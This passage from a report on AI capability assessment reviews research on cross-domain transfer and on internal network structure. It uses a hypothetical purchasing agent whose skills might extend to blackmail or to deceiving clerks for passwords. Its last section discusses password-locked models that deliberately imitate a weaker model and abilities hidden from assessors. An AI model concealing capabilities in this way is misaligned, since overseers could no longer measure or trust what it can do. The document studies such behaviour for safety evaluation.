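An assessor can still use published scores to judge what to expect. If models that match the manufacturer's agent at buying supplies nearly always plan warehouses well too, the agent's poor warehouse plan is unusual and needs an explanation, which has to come from tests on the agent itself.

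### Training on one subject and testing on the rest

Comparing a model's scores before and after some training avoids most of these problems. Both versions have the same size and pretraining, so those factors can't explain a difference between their scores. An assessor can record the results in a transfer matrix, which has a row for each subject used in training and a column for each subject tested. Each cell contains the change in score.

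Most recent experiments of this sort use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models, each already trained with reinforcement learning, with their earlier versions on 16 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into maths, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains that a model's training covered, and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

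These averages are weaker evidence of a boundary than they look, because they depend heavily on two programming models. Those two gained 30 and 25 points in the domains they were trained in, and without them the average change in trained domains is a loss of 0.2 points. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their trained domains.

The gains of those two models are also suspicious. One scored 0.5% on a set of simple Python exercises before the training and 77% afterwards, but a smaller model from the same family scored 67% with no such training. The larger model can hardly have been that much worse at programming, so before the training it was more likely giving answers that the testing software couldn't read.

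Hu and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because they controlled the training. They took one small model and trained three copies of it, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before | After maths | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
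| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

No copy improved significantly on the other two domains taken together, although maths training helped with some programming. Among the 18 existing models, maths and code had seemed to help each other, but in the controlled runs the help went mainly from maths to code.

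Training on knowledge-heavy subjects did not even carry over within that group. The copy trained on them improved on its training problems but got worse at the subjects overall. Similarly, one of the 18 existing models fell from 61% to 29% on a law benchmark and from 32% to 28% on the finance benchmark after its developers trained it on finance.

Training on code more than doubled the score on BigCodeBench but cut the score on HumanEval by 12 points, so treating code as one domain means averaging a large gain with a large loss.

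Hu and colleagues took their three domains from earlier work and then looked for a way to justify them. They had one language model solve 1,470 of the test problems and another label each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, calculating or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, using a number that is zero when two mixes are identical. It was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. But the average difference between two benchmarks within the knowledge domain was 0.19. On this evidence, one could just as well split medicine, law and finance into three domains and treat maths and code as one, which would make the improvement from maths to code a gain within a single domain.

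The pattern doesn't seem to depend on details of the method. Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with a different learning algorithm, and again with a different starting model, and each time the gain in maths exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points. But with the different starting model, scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points, so training on one domain doesn't always harm the others.

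### Six domains instead of three

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, divided reasoning more finely, into maths, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and tables. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

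Maths, code and science improved readily whichever domain the model practised, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model practised them directly. The pattern was much the same for both sizes of model. A model trained on a mixture of all six domains usually did as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, although the mixed model practised six times as many problems in total.

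Difficulty mattered as well as subject. Training on other domains helped with the easier maths and programming benchmarks, but much less with the hardest ones. Cheng and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on maths problems of every level and another on mostly hard ones. The second copy scored higher on a difficult maths competition (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on the programming benchmark HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%).

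How much maths practice helps a model write code therefore depends on which maths problems it practises and which programs it then has to write. An assessor who sorts problems only by subject could mistake a limit on difficulty for a limit on subject. If the purchasing agent handles easy orders well and a hard warehouse plan badly, the assessor should also test it on a hard order and an easy warehouse plan.

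Cheng and colleagues' domains also vary in breadth. Their logic domain includes both word puzzles about who lives in which house and coloured grids in which the solver must discover a visual rule. These tasks have little in common beyond the label, so a low score for transfer into "logic" could come from either.

### The order of training

The clearest published matrix comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems each from four domains, and recorded the change in percentage points:

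| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The domains differ greatly in breadth. "Logic" is a single type of problem, in which some people always lie, others always tell the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. "Puzzles" covers 36 types. This may be why practice raised the logic score by 77 points and the puzzle score by only 27.

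Yang and colleagues describe transfer into logic and puzzles as negligible, and transfer into science as moderate. Yet puzzle training raised the logic score by 12.8 points, almost exactly as much as logic training raised the science score. Small differences in the table may also be noise, since the four copies came from the same model but their maths scores at the start of training ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%.

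The effect of training on a subject also depends on what the model was trained on before. In a separate set of tests, a copy trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. After further training on maths, its science score fell to 25.4%. A copy trained on maths first and science second scored 40.8% in science.

The differences were even larger with three subjects. Training on logic, then maths, then science produced an average score of 70.0%, while science, then maths, then logic produced 56.3%. The model trained in the second order scored only 63.8% even in logic, its last subject, compared with 88.1% for a copy trained only on logic. Mixing the three subjects gave the best average, 71.9%.

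An entry in a transfer matrix therefore describes what happened to a model with a particular training history, not a fixed relationship between two subjects. The separability ratio similarly depends on the background that the assessor assumes.

### Learning from games

Games are appealing for training because their rules contain no school subjects, so any improvement in maths has to come from something more general. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a trading game against copies of themselves, and rewarded them only for winning.

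Training on games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in maths, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Other models gained between 1.4 and 10.1 points, and the smallest gain was in a model that its developers had already trained extensively to reason.

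To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had another language model look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. These are the shares in which each habit appeared late in training:

| Habit | Games | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one at a time | 72% | 71% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |
| Calculating an expected value | 78% | 28% |

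Liu and colleagues interpret these percentages as rates of transfer, nearly perfect for working through cases and much lower for expected values, but this interpretation is doubtful. Many maths problems don't involve chance, so a model could use expected values whenever they helped and still use them in only 28% of its solutions. A model that had never played a game would also work through cases in some of its solutions, so the 71% can't all be due to the games.

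Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, criticise the method because it rewards any winning move. A model could win at poker with a rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which is of no use in maths. They also ran Liu and colleagues' published code on the same model. The average score on the eight benchmarks rose from about 33.1% before training on the games to 37.5% afterwards, a gain of 4.4 points compared with the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported. The score on one maths competition didn't improve, and on another it fell from 50% to 45%.

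Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had an interest in beating Liu and colleagues' method and no reason to get the best out of it. They still found the effect, though it was weaker. Their own method, which gives more credit for games in which the reasoning is abstract, averages about 43.3% on the eight benchmarks, slightly less than Liu and colleagues originally reported for theirs.

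Transfer from one game to another is uneven too. Liu and colleagues tested their models against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Practising poker raised the win rate in the trading game from 15.6% to 28.7%, but practising the trading game lowered the win rate in poker from 21.5% to 16.8%. These results give no basis for inferring a purchasing agent's skill at bluffing from its practice at trading.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GIFT* that whether practice at one task helps or harms another can depend on the size of the model. They used noughts and crosses and "matrix games", in which each player chooses a move from a table of pay-offs. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, practice at either game improved the other. In a model with 7 billion, practice at noughts and crosses raised the score in matrix games from 40% to 57%, but practice at matrix games cut the score in noughts and crosses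 from 40% to 23%. Noughts and crosses also made the larger model worse at maths, while matrix games improved its maths almost as much as maths training did.

All the training experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion weights, which are small by present standards. An assessor can copy the experiments' designs but shouldn't assume that their numerical results apply to a much larger system.

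### Why transfer doesn't sort subjects into domains

Dividing subjects into separate domains requires a relation such as "belongs to the same domain as". The relation must be symmetric, so if maths belongs with science, science belongs with maths. It must also be transitive, so if science belongs with maths and maths belongs with logic, science belongs with logic.

Transfer needn't have either property, and Yang and colleagues' figures for three subjects have neither. Each entry in the table below is the gain from training on one subject as a percentage of the gain from training on the tested subject itself. For example, science training raised the maths score by 20.8 points and maths training raised it by 25.7, so the entry is 20.8 ÷ 25.7, or 81%.

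| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 100% | 33% | 12% |
| Science | 81% | 100% | 5% |
| Logic | 94% | 49% | 100% |

Training on science raises maths scores by most of what training on maths would, but training on maths raises science scores by only a third of what training on science would. If 40% of the gain is enough to put two subjects in the same domain, maths and science share a domain when the model is trained on science but not when it is trained on maths.

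One could insist that the help go both ways, which makes the relation symmetric. The result then depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Pairs that help each other | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | All three pairs | One |
| 10% | Maths and science; maths and logic | No consistent division |
| 20% | Maths and science | Two: maths with science, and logic alone |
| 40% | None | Three |

With a 10% threshold, maths belongs with science and with logic, but science and logic don't belong together. One could put all three in one domain because maths belongs with both of the others, but science and logic would then share a domain even though practising science provides only 5% of the benefit of practising logic.

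How close two subjects appear also depends on the unit. Maths training raised the science and logic scores by the same 9.0 points, so both are equally close to maths in points. But science is nearly three times closer than logic when the gains are measured as shares of what direct practice achieves.

In these experiments, the distance between two subjects depends on which one was used for training. If we define distance as 100% minus the share in the table, science and maths are 19 apart when the training was in science and 67 apart when it was in maths. An assessor can report such distances without dividing the subjects into domains. The head of security, for example, cares how far practice at purchasing takes the agent towards deceiving a clerk, and doesn't need to know the effect in the other direction.

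If people need a division, someone has to choose the cut-off, preferably before seeing the matrix. A large gap in the figures, like the one between tractors and helicopters in the earlier example, would make the choice easy, but Yang and colleagues' figures have no such gap.

A transfer matrix also leaves out some of the ways practice in one subject can help with another, because it usually records how well a model does at the new subject with no practice in it. Practice in purchasing might leave the password score unchanged but still make the password skill much quicker to learn. The assessor could detect this only by measuring the separability ratio.

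### What the model had already read

The most serious problem with all these experiments is that none of the subjects was new to the models. Their pretraining data included text about maths, law, poker and blackmail. When researchers call a domain unseen, they mean that it was absent from the last stage of training.

A gain in an unseen domain may therefore have at least three explanations:

- The model learned a way of reasoning in one subject that also works in the other.
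- The model could already do the other subject, and training of almost any kind made it use that ability more reliably. This is elicitation.
- The model learned to finish its answer and put it where the testing software looks for it.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning is not the whole explanation. Practising puzzles about liars improved the model's maths almost as much as practising maths did, though the puzzles probably taught it little maths. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining included a lot of maths, which the later training brought out. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that maths, code and science gain from any training because they are common in pretraining, while logic, simulation and tables are rarer. Neither group measured how much of each subject was in the pretraining data, so this explanation is still a plausible guess.

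Yang and colleagues used a four-option multiple-choice science test, on which random guessing would score 25%. Their model started at about 10%, probably because many of its answers were in a form the software couldn't read. Maths training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, and we can't tell how much of that gain had anything to do with science.

Researchers can partly control for gains that come from learning the instructions or the format. Cheng and colleagues kept training until scores levelled off, so that the model would finish learning to follow the instructions early on, and repeated the experiment on a larger model that followed instructions better from the start. Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. If the improvement in maths had come only from getting used to the format, that model should have improved too, but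 it didn't.

Other research suggests that elicitation can have large effects. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved at maths after training with random rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, or on a single example. These effects were strong in the Qwen family of models and much weaker in others. Most of the models in the transfer experiments described here belong to that family or derive from it.

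A common way to separate elicitation from learning is to let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. With 64 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, about 96%. If training raises its success rate to 50%, its single-attempt performance improves tenfold, but it could already find the solution. If the untrained model fails however often it tries and the trained one succeeds, the training probably added something.

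Cheng and colleagues applied this test to their own models, and the results varied by subject. On a maths competition, their smaller model's advantage over its untrained version disappeared at 64 attempts, which suggests elicitation. On puzzles about who lives in which house, both trained models could solve problems that the untrained versions didn't. But the larger model kept its advantage in maths throughout, so the result depends on the model as well as the subject. It also depends on the settings, because a model does better over many attempts when it chooses words more randomly. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend treating pass@k as informative but not conclusive.

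Elicitation counts against a claim of bounded competence, because it means the supposed boundary was only a habit of not using an ability the model already had.

A zero in the matrix can be equally misleading, because the model may already have had the skill before training. One of Liu and colleagues' models scored 89.3% on a maths competition both before and after playing games. Similarly, if the agent could already get a password from eight clerks out of ten before it trained on purchasing, the training might add nothing, and the head of security would see a reassuring zero. She should ask for the starting score as well as the change.

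## Testing the boundary inside the network

Scores can't show whether the purchasing agent uses the same parts of its network to plan an order and to plan a warehouse. An assessor with access to the weights can record the activity inside the network during each task and then interfere with that activity.

A language model's network has several dozen layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward neurons then process the information at a single position. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, that depends on the text. To find out whether a neuron matters to a task, researchers can change its activation and see whether the answer changes. But testing each neuron this way takes at least one run of the model, and a large model has more than a million neurons, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead.

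### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the importance of every neuron at once. It requires two versions of a problem that differ slightly and have different correct answers. For the purchasing agent, the original might be "The limit is €50 and the quote is €40. Approve or refuse?", and the alternative might be the same with a quote of €60. The assessor runs the model on both and gives each neuron a score:

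attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

Here z is the neuron's activation in each version. The gradient g is how much the model's preference for "approve" over "refuse" would rise if the activation rose by one unit. The procedure that computes gradients during training can find g for every neuron in a single pass.

Here are two neurons with invented numbers:

| | z_original | z_alternative | Difference | g | Attribution |
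|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Neuron 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Neuron 2 responds more strongly to the change in price but hardly affects the answer. Neuron 1 both responds to the price and affects the answer. If the model's preference for "approve" is 2.0 on the original problem, giving neuron 1 its activation from the alternative should reduce the preference to about 1.4.

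This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change and the formula assumes that a larger change has a proportional effect. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that the basic method is often inaccurate. They improve it by computing gradients at several points between the two versions, but the estimates are still more reliable for ranking components than for measuring the size of their effects.

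### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to compare 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They took their four domains from neuroscience, which associates each with a different network in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as continuing "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is".
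- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether a rubber duck will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

The models did well in every domain, with average scores between 81% and 85%.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set had 2,000 neurons, these averages would correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons.

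They then checked the estimates by ablation. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
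|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has a large influence on the overall figure because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 pairings within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19.1 points, still about eight times the loss across domains. The evidence for a separate social domain is the weakest, because the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

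Han and colleagues also had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. Its groups closely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The domains came from earlier research on brains, so this is better evidence than a boundary drawn around a system's successes afterwards. But they told the program to make four groups, so the match doesn't show that four is the right number.

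### Could the four groups come from the questions?

Tasks in one domain tend to share vocabulary. Social problems mention friends and feelings, while physical ones mention materials and liquids, so the method might be finding neurons that respond to topics. To check this, Han and colleagues regrouped the tasks by similarity of wording or meaning, using four measures. The highest agreement between these groupings and the four domains was only 0.39.

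They also checked whether two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The tasks did, but the effect of domain was much smaller after controlling for the meaning of whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than after controlling for the other measures of similarity (0.38 to 0.47). Similarity of meaning may therefore explain some of the overlap. None of the measures came from the model's middle layers, where a neuron might respond to anything about feelings without doing any social reasoning.

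Another check used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time in language, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the other domains. Those lower scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The questions and the method therefore don't produce the full pattern by themselves. This check would be more convincing with a model that responded to the differences between versions but answered incorrectly, because GPT-2 responded to them too little to give the method much to measure.

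The pattern appeared in all six models, but its strength depends on how many neurons one counts. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. In one model, ablating the top 5% reduced performance by 43 points within domains and 17 points across them. Han and colleagues explain that the most specialised neurons rank highest, and that large sets overlap more anyway. Both points are fair, but a shared operation could still depend on lower-ranked neurons. Even near the top, overlap across domains is well above chance. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a network of two million would share about two neurons, whereas the sets from different domains shared 117.

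The ablation method also matters. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative problem removes its contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons in the same model to zero or to their average activation, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 33 points to 6 with zeros and 8 with averages, and the loss within social reasoning fell from 6 points to about 2. The differences between domains remained, but the model kept most of its ability, so an assessor shouldn't conclude that a developer could remove social reasoning by deleting these neurons.

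### How a shared planner could stay hidden

Suppose the purchasing agent has a neuron that helps it work back from any deadline. The assessor asks when to order gloves that take nine days to ship, then changes nine days to eight. The neuron has the same function in both versions, so its activation might be 3.0 each time. Even with a gradient of 0.9, more than twice that of neuron 1, its attribution would be (3.0 − 3.0) × 0.9 = 0.

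Neurons that represent the shipping time would get high scores, while neurons that start or direct the planning could get none. If the same thing happened with warehouses, the two tasks would seem to use separate neurons even though one planner served both. Part of the planner would still show up, because neurons that represent intermediate dates would change with the shipping time. But the kind of ablation that Han and colleagues mainly used wouldn't reveal the rest, since replacing a value of 3.0 with 3.0 does nothing. Their checks on vocabulary, on GPT-2 and on the number of neurons don't address this problem.

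Their tasks also involve little planning. Each requires a short answer without written working. Some require two or three steps of arithmetic or logic, but none requires the model to choose a series of actions to achieve a goal, or to change a plan after a setback. The scores come only from the position just before the answer, so they leave out work done at earlier positions while the model was processing the problem. They also exclude attention heads, which move information between positions.

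The brain network that neuroscientists associate with formal reasoning is active during many kinds of demanding tasks, and they think it provides general control. It resembles one of Fodor's horizontal faculties more than a module for mathematics. An AI model with a distinct group of neurons for formal reasoning might likewise use them for hard problems in other subjects.

An assessor looking for a planner inside the network should compare a problem that requires planning with a similar one that doesn't. The second problem could contain the same dates and products but also state the order date. Neurons that work back from the deadline should then be more active on the first problem.

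### False beliefs and boxes

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a comparison of this kind to look for the parts of a network that handle theory of mind. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to say where Tom will look first. A control story describes an out-of-date printed bus schedule, and the model has to say what the schedule shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's requires reasoning about a belief.

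The researchers tested whether the same parts of a network also handle pragmatic language use, such as understanding irony or an indirect request. In 20 models, they found the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story and set those units to zero, up to 1% of all units. A unit here is a single number in a layer's output, and attention heads and feed-forward neurons both contribute to it.

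Scores fell on tests of both theory of mind and pragmatics, and they fell more than when the researchers removed an equal number of the units that had responded least to the difference between the stories. Scores on general language tests showed no clear fall. But the results didn't confirm another prediction, that pragmatics would be damaged more than general language. The researchers tried eight ways of choosing the units, and only three accounted for the difference from the control. Using the stories about what speakers mean was not one of the three, even though those stories seem closest to pragmatics.

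Removing the units also damaged the models' tracking of which box contained which object, about as much as it damaged theory of mind. The shared units may therefore serve to keep track of things in general. Predicting where Tom will look requires tracking where the keys were and when he left, as well as what he believes. Chandra and colleagues' programming language for reasoning about minds separates these tasks by design, but a trained network may not.

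Hanna and colleagues have criticised earlier work for setting activations to zero, because a network rarely encounters so many zeros in normal use and may perform badly for that reason alone. The steady language scores partly answer this criticism. The result still gives the head of security reason to expect that an agent's skills at following negotiations and deceptions could depend on the same units.

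### Counting shared parts or testing what they can do

Two ways of comparing the same networks can lead to different conclusions. In five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, Hanna and colleagues compared formal language skill, which means getting the form of words and sentences right, with functional skill, which means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. ("Formal" here is unrelated to the formal reasoning in the 46 tasks.)

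For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task when the rest of the network receives activations from an altered problem. They measured how well a circuit works by its faithfulness:

F = (m_circuit − m_altered) ÷ (m_full − m_altered)

Each m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Suppose the full model scores 0.9, the model scores −0.7 when all its activations come from the altered problem, and the circuit scores 0.66. Then F is (0.66 + 0.7) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.85, the level Hanna and colleagues required.

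The two kinds of skill were hardly separate when measured by shared connections. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers, and most of the connections the circuits shared were between those layers.

The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits had 0.14 on other functional tasks. When circuits of one kind were run on tasks of the other kind, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. All of these scores are low, but a program that grouped tasks by which circuits could do them put all the formal tasks together. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while a circuit's performance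 depends most on the important ones.

The low overlap among formal tasks seems to conflict with the distinct language group that Han and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that Han and colleagues counted only the top neurons, while Hanna and colleagues included everything needed to keep 85% of the performance. The models and many of the tasks also differed. An assessor who reports that two tasks "share 11% of their parts" should therefore state which parts, how many, and how the overlap was measured.

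### Separate parts that do the same work

A network could contain two copies of an operation, or two versions that differ only slightly, much as two purchasing offices could use identical copies of a spreadsheet. The offices would share no files, but they would do their sums in the same way.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how models follow instructions. They copy the weights of one component from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it was trained from, then check whether an internal signal associated with following the instruction returns. This helps distinguish components that store an ability from those that are active only because they pass on what others have computed.

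The researchers studied six instructions, including writing without commas, adding a title and writing entirely in capitals. In each case, neurons in early layers helped to create the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on, and later neurons turned it into text. But the instructions used partly separate components. The most important ones differed between instructions, and when the researchers restored the 2,000 most important early neurons for one instruction, that instruction usually recovered most, while the others recovered only partly.

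Sun and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a shortcut can lose. Testing every neuron exactly in a model with 3 billion weights took about 25 hours, while a gradient-based estimate took six seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, but on only 49% in a model with 13 billion weights. Like attribution patching, the shortcut assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, though it estimates the effects of changing weights rather than activations.

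Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, tested whether an operation can be identified by its location in a network. They built small networks from known programs that rearranged lists, for example by reversing them, and arranged for the same operation to sometimes run through different parts of a network. Twelve examples gave 66 pairs to classify as the same operation or different ones. Classifying the pairs by which attention heads the examples shared was correct for only 33, no better than tossing a coin.

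Their own method got all 66 right. It records the network's internal state before and after each operation, and checks whether one rule can predict the change in both examples as well as two separate rules can. The result shows that low overlap can be a very poor guide to whether two tasks use the same operation, though real language models are much messier than these small networks, and attention heads are not feed-forward neurons.

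### Looking for planning that serves several subjects

Chen and colleagues also looked for reusable operations in ordinary language models. They gave a model a table of people and asked for one person's details, which requires it to select a record and then look up a field. In one example, they copied the model's internal state after it had selected Alice to find her job, and put it into a run where the model had been asked for Bob's city. The model returned Alice's city, so the copied state specified whose record to read but not which detail to report. The transfer worked every time in two models and 83% of the time in a third.

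The researchers then linked three operations they had found in separate tasks (looking up a value, adding and comparing) to solve a new problem about calibrating sensors. The chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a version that used the model's own internal states. This is evidence that such operations can work outside the tasks they came from. But the researchers chose and linked the operations themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model does the same when it plans a purchase.

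Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, separated the subject of a question from what is asked about it. When they asked a small model for the capital of China, suppressed the components for "China" and "capital", and strengthened those for "Nigeria" and "language", the model answered "English". These double swaps succeeded 90% of the time for facts about countries and 64% for translating words, but only 19% for changing verbs, such as putting them in the past tense. How well an operation separates from its subject matter may therefore depend on the operation. All of these operations are also much simpler than planning.

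Research on planning has mostly looked at how models prepare for words they haven't yet written. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model is planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also affects the words that lead up to it, so finding information about the word inside the model isn't enough. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" if it is going to write "accountant".

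They tested five models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and only the largest consistently chose "an" when it should. Inside the models they found features (patterns of activity that stand for particular ideas) representing "accountant". Suppressing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them helped. But the models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets, even when they had identified a rhyme in advance.

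The features seemed to represent the planned word wherever it came up, not planning itself. Similarly, an assessor who looked for the purchasing agent's goals might find "gloves" in one task and "storage racks" in another, but the network could still use the same procedure to work back from both. To find out, the assessor would have to test how the network gets from a goal to a first step, as Chen and colleagues did for looking up records. This work has neither located nor ruled out a general planner that serves several subjects.

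### What separate neurons say about bounded competence

Finding that two subjects use separate neurons doesn't show that a system's competence is bounded. The models that Han and colleagues studied used largely different top neurons for social and physical reasoning, but they were good at both. The purchasing agent could likewise use separate neurons for bargaining and blackmail and be excellent at both.

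Separate neurons are better evidence about what would happen if somebody changed the system. If ablating the neurons for bargaining leaves blackmail intact, a developer who makes the agent worse at bargaining shouldn't expect it to become worse at blackmail. Han and colleagues also suggest that using separate neurons may let a network learn about one subject without overwriting what it has learned about another. That could help explain why training in one domain sometimes has little effect on others, though they didn't test this.

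If bargaining and blackmail share neurons, the head of security has more reason to worry, provided those neurons are used for reasoning. Both tasks require the agent to read and write English, so she should ask for a control task that does too, such as summarising a seller's email. If removing a set of neurons ruins bargaining and blackmail but leaves the summaries unharmed, the two probably depend on something more specific than language. Practice at bargaining might then also make the agent better at blackmail, which she could check with a transfer test.

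Evidence from inside the network is most useful when it helps explain a failure. Suppose the agent plans orders well and warehouses badly, and the assessor finds that the same operation works backward from the deadline in both. The agent then probably doesn't lack a planner for warehouses, and the assessor should check whether it lacks facts about forklifts.

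## Telling missing ability from missing knowledge and from added restrictions

An agent that plans orders well but plans warehouses badly may be unable to reason about floor space. It may instead be able to reason about floor space but not know how much room a forklift needs to turn. Or its developer may have trained it not to plan warehouses. In each case, the manufacturer sees only a bad plan or no plan.

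An open refusal is easy to recognise, but some restrictions look exactly like inability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes language models that researchers trained to imitate a much weaker model, including its mistakes, unless the prompt contained a password. Missing knowledge can be hard to see too, because a model that doesn't know a measurement may write down a plausible one. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that people have sometimes discovered a model's hidden abilities long after its release.

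The cause of a limit determines how long it will last. A restriction lasts until somebody edits an instruction or retrains the model a little, missing knowledge until somebody gives the model the relevant manual, and missing reasoning ability until somebody trains the model at length or replaces it.

### What a restriction adds to the distance between two subjects

Someone could take an agent that reasons well about blue cars and add a restriction that stops it from reasoning about red ones. According to Arbital, this restriction increases the distance between the two domains only by the amount of work needed to untangle and delete it.

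Suppose the purchasing agent would need 40 training examples to plan warehouses well, and its developer adds a refusal that takes another 60 to undo. The total is now 100, so warehouse planning seems two and a half times as far away as before. But the extra 60 measure only how thoroughly the developer blocked it, and the developer could have put the same barrier between gloves and packaging.

Restrictions can still be useful, since a permission that only an administrator can change may outlast a gap in the agent's knowledge that any colleague could fill by email. But they aren't evidence about the agent's reasoning, so an assessor should look for them before testing anything else by reading the agent's instructions, listing its filters, and asking whether the developer trained it to decline the subject. If so, the assessor can ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which has had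 no training to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting such a version and fine-tuning the model on the task as two common ways to bring out what a model can do.

### Facts, examples and familiar terms

With any restrictions out of the way, the assessor can change one thing at a time and see whether the score rises.

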